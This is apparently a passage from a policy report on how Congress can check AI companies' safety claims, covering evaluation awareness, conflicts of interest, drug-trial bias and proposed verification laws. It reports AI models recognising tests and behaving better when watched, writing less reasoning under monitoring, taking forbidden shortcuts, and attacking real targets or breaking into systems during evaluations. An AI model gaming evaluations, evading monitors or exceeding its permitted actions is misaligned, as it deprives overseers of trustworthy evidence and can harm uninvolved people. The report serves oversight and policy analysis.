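A company's interest can be hard to identify, though. A warning about biological weapons may seem to go against the interest of a company that sells AI, but it may also help a company with a reputation for caution or lead to rules that burden its competitors more. Amodei said he would accept a substantial slowdown in AI development, which would probably cost Anthropic money. That makes his warning only somewhat more credible, because he proposed that the slowdown apply to the whole industry.

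Rejecting all company testimony would also discourage companies from offering useful information. Milgrom noted that a buyer could in principle ignore everything a salesman said, leaving the salesman no reason to say anything useful. He considered this unrealistic because buyers would not ignore precise information. Congress gets more useful information from companies if it visibly gives more weight to detailed, checkable claims than to vague ones.

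How much confirmation Congress needs also depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $2 billion of harm if a danger is real. It is worth adopting only if the danger is more than 50 percent likely to be real. The senator in the first example would reject the precaution after hearing the company, when the probability is 40 percent, but would adopt it after the outside check raises the probability to 67 percent.

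If the same precaution would prevent $20 billion of harm, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent. The senator would then have supported it before the hearing, and neither the testimony nor the outside check would change that decision. Funding for better safety tests, which Amodei recommended, is probably closer to this second case. A licensing system that could keep models off the market is closer to the first, so it needs stronger evidence.

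### Models that recognise a test

Publishing the full method and data would solve most of these problems, but it would not help if a model behaves differently during a test. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

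In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. A model can consider whether it is being evaluated and behave normally whatever it concludes, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in nearly every run.

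A small experiment by a blogger shows how much a result can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, worked on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The author called the work very tentative, and it measured only one task. Still, a company that published only the 7 percent figure would have left out that the rate was about five times higher without the added sentence.

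Companies have begun to report how often their models suspect they are being tested, but those rates don't show how much the suspicion affects the models' behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had flagged evaluation awareness in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the awareness seemed to affect a choice the model made. But cheema argued that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

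Experts with access to the models can also disagree about how to explain a finding. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagreed about why. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Only better training would make them safer in ordinary use.

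Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a safe model passes 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time. A pass would then raise belief in a model's safety from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If the unsafe model recognised the test half the time and always behaved well when it did, it would pass 55 percent of the time, and a pass would raise belief only to about 63 percent.

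Releasing the prompts, outputs and scores would not reveal the error, because anyone who repeated the test would give the model the same clues and probably get the same misleading result. Publication could even make the problem worse, since later models trained on the test material might recognise it more easily.

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The hardest problems that any earlier model it tested could solve this way would take about six minutes. Noticing that a task looks like a test is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute problem. In OpenAI's own tests, its agents wrote noticeably less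 reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Bad behaviour in a test remains useful evidence even if the model suspected the situation was artificial. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

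The researchers therefore recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when a model writes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic had explained its own three break-ins, one of which may have involved the same model, by saying that the models had believed the internet was a simulation. The researchers' findings weaken that explanation. The models may well have written that the internet was a simulation, but the institute's experiments show that such a statement doesn't establish why a model attacked, or that it would have stopped if it had known the targets were real.

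## The conflict of interest in firms testing their own systems

A company that tests its own AI system chooses the test, runs it and has a financial interest in the result. When the result has more than one plausible explanation, as with Anthropic's three break-ins, the company also usually decides which one Congress hears first. Facebook's leaked research showed how a company in this position can give a reassuring account of troubling results. AI companies have the same motive to reassure, but they may also profit from alarm, so a member of Congress can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that things are worse than the witness says.

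### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

A bad safety result can delay a launch, frighten customers or invite a lawsuit, and the sums at stake have become very large. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'*, cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. The company was preparing to go public, possibly that fall. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that OpenAI was reshuffling its leadership ahead of its own offering.

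A company can also benefit from warning about its own systems. Warnings can lead to rules that burden rivals, earn the company a reputation for candour, or advertise the product, since security teams will want to buy a model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws.

Clark's unpublished comparison made DeepSeek's models look dangerous and Claude look careful, and it also suited Anthropic's goal of keeping advanced chips out of China. Claims like this need the most outside checking because the company has no competing interest to restrain it.

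### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Anthropic's critics use the term for a company that promotes rules its competitors will struggle to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, found it "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

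Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge about Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The critics have interests too, since Meta had released its own models openly and Sacks came from an industry that invests in startups.

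Amodei's main reply concerned SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law covered it. The Decoder wrote that no other major AI company openly backed the bill, and that OpenAI had reportedly tried to pressure its supporters with legal threats. If the bill had been a good way to entrench the biggest AI companies, OpenAI would have had reason to support it.

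This answers the complaint about startups fairly well, but it answers LeCun less well because the exemption does nothing for open models from large companies. Backing SB 53 also probably required little of Anthropic, since it already published its safety protocols.

Anthropic had been more hesitant about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required safety testing. It supported the bill only after influencing changes to it, and even then Amodei wrote that he was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He later told KQED that requiring precise tests would have been too rigid because they would quickly go out of date. That worry is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it is also convenient for the companies, because a law that doesn't prescribe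 tests lets them choose their own.

Another reply is that people with less to gain share the warnings. Russell and Bengio, the academics who testified beside Amodei in 2023, were also worried about advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who became chief scientist of the British government's AI institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Nobody can test that estimate, but this agreement makes it hard to believe that companies invented the general danger to suppress competition.

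Russell and Bengio's testimony gives little support to any particular unpublished finding. They are computer scientists, and there is no sign that they had seen the data from Anthropic's biology study. A company's motive to raise alarm makes a false alarm more likely, but it doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Sacks could be right that Anthropic benefits from fear, and its models could still be dangerous.

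### Where bias can enter a test

A company can influence a result without falsifying anything, because testing involves many choices, such as which tests to run, that usually have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI may not have thought of the right tests, but a company that wants to launch a model has less reason than an outsider to look for tests the model might fail.

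The results also depend on which version of the model a firm tests. Tests without safeguards show roughly what a thief could do with a stolen model, while tests with safeguards show what an ordinary customer could do. Both are worth running, but a witness who reports only one can make the same model sound frightening or harmless. Amodei's biology finding came from a version without the public model's monitoring.

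Companies also decide when to stop testing. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing a noisy test by luck, and the company retests it after each failure, up to five tests. The model then has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Retesting after fixing a fault is normal, but an outsider who never hears about the failures can't tell whether the model was fixed or passed by luck. Red-teaming can be biased toward finding danger instead, since testers who keep going until they get a dangerous answer will usually get one.

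Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a company post on safety, arguing that it tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that standard, a weak test favours release. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 prompts without giving one, and a company that needs proof of danger would then release it. If the company needed proof of safety instead, it would want about 300 clean answers before it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent.

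Companies sometimes fail their own models. Kahn noted in an August newsletter that OpenAI had rated an unreleased model called Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in early October after the model failed its safety tests. These decisions were presumably expensive, which makes them better evidence of good faith than any statement. However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after the news of the "critical" rating. If this was the same model, it matters whether the company had changed the model, the safeguards around it or its view of how much protection was enough.

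An AI company controls most of what it publishes, even where the law requires some disclosure. A California Assembly analysis of what appears to be SB 53 lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers must instead give summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. There are good security reasons for confidentiality, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so these may be the assessments Congress would most want to read.

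Finally, the people who approve a release work for a company that wants the release to go ahead. OpenAI's safety leadership has changed often. Gizmodo listed a series of departures up to July 2026, when the head of OpenAI's safety teams left days after the former leader of another team, which the company had disbanded in February. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an OECD entry partly written by AI, records that the company then disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks. The people who can explain an old test may therefore have left by the time Congress asks about it, although these changes don't show that managers overruled anyone.

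### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how much sponsors' interests bias study results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, compared drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies funded by others. It drew on 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

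The table shows their results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means sponsored studies reached the outcome 27 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. A dash means the review's summary gives no rating.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
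| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | — |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | — |

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the bias. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients randomly or following them up, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so a careful reader of the methods would often have found nothing wrong. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, which is a problem for Congress because members mostly hear conclusions.

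These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that companies might fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by examining psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials paid for solely by Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. It was the most effective drug in its trial about 67 percent of the time with sponsorship, compared with 39 percent without.

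Most of the gap arose because trials with results favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because successful trials attract more citations. Full protocols were available for most of the 409 trials, but those trials were no less likely to favour the sponsor. Data from only five trials were available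 to others.

The comparison with AI has limits. Safety tests are more like studies of a drug's harms than of its benefits, and the Cochrane evidence is weakest on harms, ranging from a large bias in the sponsor's favour to a substantial one against it. A drug company also nearly always wants its product to look good, whereas an AI company may gain from results that make its system look either good or bad, so the medical figures can't show the direction of its bias.

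AI companies probably have more room for bias than drug companies in some respects. The trials Oostrom studied were randomised and double-blind and had standard outcomes, while an AI company can write its own test. Its planned tests usually aren't publicly registered either, so outsiders may never learn that an unwelcome result exists. But anyone can try prompts on a released chatbot for very little money, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. Outsiders can therefore catch a false claim about a public model fairly quickly, though not one about an unreleased model or a private test.

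### Published tests and outside disagreement

AI companies publish test results but usually leave out some of the information that outsiders need to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that developers tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but are weak on methods, outside involvement and reproducibility. They also reveal too little about whether test questions appeared in the training data, which Marcus complained about to the Senate in 2023.

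The average company scored 40 out of 100 on the index, down from 58 in 2024. The average can fall when the index changes its questions or adds companies, so the pattern of gaps is probably more informative than the drop. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored above average, as did signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Signing may have made companies more open, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

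Even a published conclusion can lack support if the study's method has a gap, as in the Beam trial, which had no internet-only group. Outsiders sometimes accept a company's result but dispute its explanation, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's newer Claude models.

Outsiders have disputed alarming claims too. After Anthropic showed how well Claude Mythos Preview analysed software vulnerabilities, the AI security company Aisle claimed that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same work. LeCun, who had left Meta by then, dismissed the alarm as "self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. Aisle works in the same market, so it had reason to play down a rival's model. Reproducing an analysis is also easier than producing it first, because the later tester knows there is a flaw to find. But other people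 could at least partly check Aisle's claim by running the smaller models themselves.

### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International, so he knew well how the company turned its tests into public reports. He had spent three and a half years there, so he probably joined just after it published the GPT-4 system card that Altman cited to the Senate.

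On October 3, 2026, Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He added that the failures this approach brings become more serious as models become more capable, and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

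His complaint was about care rather than honesty. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thought new laws alone would not be enough.

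OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. According to Constantin, it also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply did not address his point about pace. OpenAI's decision to shelve a launch that same week is a better answer, because a company that always put launches first would have gone ahead.

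Robinson's criticism deserves extra weight because it applies partly to reports he wrote. It is still one person's judgement of a workplace, and the breach he used as an example was already public. If he is right, a safety report can be honest and still describe hurried work. Putting the witness under oath would not reveal the hurry. Members would learn more by asking when each test began and ended, and how long reviewers had between the last result and the decision to launch.

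### Outside experts who depend on the company

Hiring outsiders reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. In medicine, Ahn, Keyhani and their colleagues found that more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reported that those ties were associated with positive results even after the researchers accounted for who had funded the trial. Money may have influenced the investigators, or companies may have sought out people who already believed in their drugs.

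AI companies can select experts in the same way. Gryphon's staff were well qualified to test Anthropic's model, but a biosecurity firm can expect more business when people worry about biological weapons. Gryphon therefore stood to gain from alarm, so its involvement could not offset any similar interest Anthropic had. Casagrande openly acknowledged that the comparison with the internet was missing, which is some evidence that Gryphon's interest did not distort his account.

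An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the company for access, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Very few companies build the most advanced models, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report. But evaluators have reason to resist this pressure, because a reputation for leniency would make their work worthless to governments. Britain's institute is government-funded and was willing to contradict Anthropic, though it too relies on companies for early access to their models.

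Researchers also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. The index disclosed this, and added that the team had finalised every score before he started and that he then left the project.

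## Ways to check a finding without publishing it

Some findings would help attackers if companies published them, such as a new method of breaking encryption, which anyone who understands it can try to use. A legislator can still ask when the company ran the test, how large it was, how it was designed, and who outside the company has seen the data.

Someone outside the company can privately check the part of a finding that is too dangerous to publish, without reading all of it. If a company has mis-scored 5 percent of its transcripts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the errors (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The checker has to draw the sample, because the company could leave the errors out.

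The table compares four ways of organising such a check.

| Arrangement | Who sees the hazardous details | Who pays | What Congress learns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or classified briefing | Members and some staff, as far as the company shows them | The company, though it costs little | The company's own account, in more detail | Nobody independent checks the account |
| Government testing | Government specialists | Taxpayers | Whatever the agency reports | Access may be voluntary, and politicians may lean on the agency |
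| Independent evaluator with guaranteed access and freedom to publish | The evaluator | Usually the company | The evaluator's conclusions, without the hazardous parts | The evaluator may want to keep its client |
| Registered protocol and redacted report | Whoever holds the sealed protocol and the full report | The company | Whether the company ran the test it had planned, and the result | The planned test may be a bad one |

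### Closed briefings

A briefing is the quickest way to check a finding. The company or a committee proposes a meeting, the company's staff choose what to present, and members ask about details that the company won't discuss in public. Amodei offered senators such a briefing in 2023. If the material is classified, only people cleared to see it can attend, and they aren't allowed to repeat it.

Information from a classified briefing is hard to use because a senator who leaves with doubts or alarm can't explain why to colleagues who weren't there, and can only ask them to trust that reaction. Few members could spot a flaw in the test, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A committee could do better by bringing its own expert and having that person draw the sample of transcripts.

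Congress could also ask for an answer in two parts. In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its restrictions on AI models in "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Whoever writes such a reply has to decide which parts really need to be secret, and critics can hold the writer accountable for what the public part says.

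### Government testing

Government specialists who already know which steps in making a weapon are difficult can judge a model's answers without anyone publishing them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, is mainly responsible for this work. An executive order that President Trump signed shortly before June 4, 2026 asks companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that the process is voluntary.

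The center's independence is in some doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may make it harder for staff to release a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours. Britain's AI Security Institute has published unwelcome results about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it works for another government, and Congress can't direct its tests.

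A government can also base a decision on its own unpublished finding. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after negotiating privately with the company. According to the letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office, later accounts described the concern as a narrow jailbreak.

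The government had already acted on this finding, but Congress was no better able to check it than it had been to check Amodei's in 2023. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what legal authority. Including them would be useful because they could at least tell Congress whether the evidence justified the government's response.

### Independent evaluators

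METR and Redwood learned a great deal in their six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI decided what they could investigate. A law could set the scope of such investigations instead. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

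According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), these verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress would receive every suspension order. A wider group of developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, and the public would get a redacted version of the audit report.

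Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, AI developers would choose their own verifiers, and a verifier that fails a model may lose a client. To limit this conflict of interest, the Commerce Department could license only verifiers it finds independent of the AI industry, and verifiers would have to report their funding sources. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent. These rules would help, but a stronger safeguard would be to have companies pay into a common fund and let the government assign the verifier.

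Access is of little use to Congress if the company can stop the evaluator from publishing. The evaluator needs to be free to state its conclusion, the limits of its access and any request the company refused. This information would not normally help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions but require a justification, so readers would have some idea of what was missing and why.

### Registered protocols

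An evaluator who arrives after a test may not know how many other tests the company ran first. To address this, the company registers its plan before testing. It writes down the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the comparison group and the result that would count as a pass, and deposits this protocol with a regulator or another trusted body. Afterwards the company publishes a report without the hazardous parts, and the trusted body checks the full report against the protocol.

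A company unwilling to hand over its questions in advance could publish a hash of the protocol instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With a good hash function, nobody can recover the questions from the string, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check whether the company has changed anything.

A hash doesn't show how many other protocols a company prepared, so the company could still hash ten and reveal only one that its model passed by luck. A public register that numbers every protocol would expose this, as long as companies had to account for every entry.

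The sponsorship bias that Oostrom measured in drug trials was smaller after journals began to require registration, which is somewhat encouraging. But registration suits structured evaluations better than red-teaming, because people exploring a new model can't list in advance everything they will try. It also wouldn't have added the internet-only group missing from Anthropic's 2023 biology study, although a reviewer who read the protocol beforehand might have asked for one.

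The nearest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act applies to verifiers, who would have to file the benchmarks, metrics and methods they planned to use when applying for a licence. They could lose the licence for departing from the plan in a way that materially impaired their work. This would make it harder for a verifier to change its methods to suit a client, but it is less strict than requiring a protocol for each test.

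### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Two companies recently reported a finding that was important and clearly dangerous to publish. On December 2, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid.

Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that the US announcement referred to the two companies' work. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer federal standards for encryption meant to withstand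 quantum computers.

A British agency that has the expertise to assess the discovery and does not sell AI models has judged the discovery to be real. Congress had far less assurance about Amodei's biology finding. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check in private, because a specialist who has the method can follow the argument or run the attack.

For some kinds of encryption, a company could prove it had found an attack without revealing the method. The checker would generate a new key pair, give the company only the public key, and see whether it could recover the private key. This works only if the attack is practical. Suppose a weakness reduced the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack would be about 270 million times easier, but a machine taking a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years. To check a finding like that, a specialist would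 have to read the company's argument.

The confirmation leaves most practical questions open. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The claim that AI companies found the threat while testing their models therefore rests on the companies and the US government.

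The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse is not reported to have said whether British cryptographers reproduced it. If they only reviewed an American assessment, both governments' statements could contain the same error.

The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. The three agencies said in their statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be right if the danger is mainly to secret government networks, or if it will take years to arrive.

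*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that after a week of conflicting warnings, the administration and the companies coordinated to calm fears. Coordinating was sensible, but it means their later statements, where they agree, count as little more than one source.

The companies' actions are some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. Both moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is probably expensive. Anthropic also does not seem to routinely withhold cryptographic research, since it published work that same week on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards.

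Congress still needs to know which government systems are exposed, how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, and how soon somebody else might find them. A classified briefing could cover this, preferably with a cryptographer who has checked the findings and works for neither company. It is unclear whether members have received such a briefing.

### California and New York

SB 53, the California law that Amodei cited in Anthropic's defence, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A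 later investigator would therefore have a record to request, unlike in the dispute over Meta's virtual reality interview.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Because a literally true statement can still be misleading, the law can cover statements that the *Bronston* decision protects in a perjury case. It is doubtful that California could apply the rule to congressional testimony, and the question seems to be untested. A company would face greater legal risk if it repeated the claim on its website, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

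SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they tell California's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A congressional committee may not count as a federal authority, so an employee who wanted to go to Congress, as Haugen did, might be safer going to the attorney general first.

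New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the state will be able to sue them over false statements. The act has no whistleblower section comparable to California's. Neither state requires a company to let outsiders test its models.

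### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government the most power to check a company's claims. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and a developer could not release an advanced model without taking part and supplying information on request, including the model's code and weights. This would largely solve the problem of access but would also put several companies' most valuable secrets in one government programme. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that it has advanced.

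The FRONTIER Act has more support from industry but has not become law either. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

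King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can update their tests as models change, which also resolves Amodei's old objection that tests fixed by law would go out of date.

The bill has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to check company testimony. It would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including their rules on transparency and incident reporting. It also seems to have dropped a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the ban in the earlier June draft, but Trahan's summary of the July bill doesn't list it.

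On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposal, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. Under it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

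Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets no licensing standards, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The objection is strong because the company being audited would also be the one buying the audit.

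To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Critics objected that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the department's order in June, because a court would at least have tested the evidence. But requiring the judge to consider only the harm of blocking goes well beyond protecting companies from arbitrary orders.

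Nobody appears to have introduced the draft as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

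On December 7 Amodei acknowledged that this part was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to what employees have, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states. That access would exceed what METR had at OpenAI. So far these are promises about future lobbying, which members of Congress can compare with the next draft.

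### Altman's case for testing without approvals

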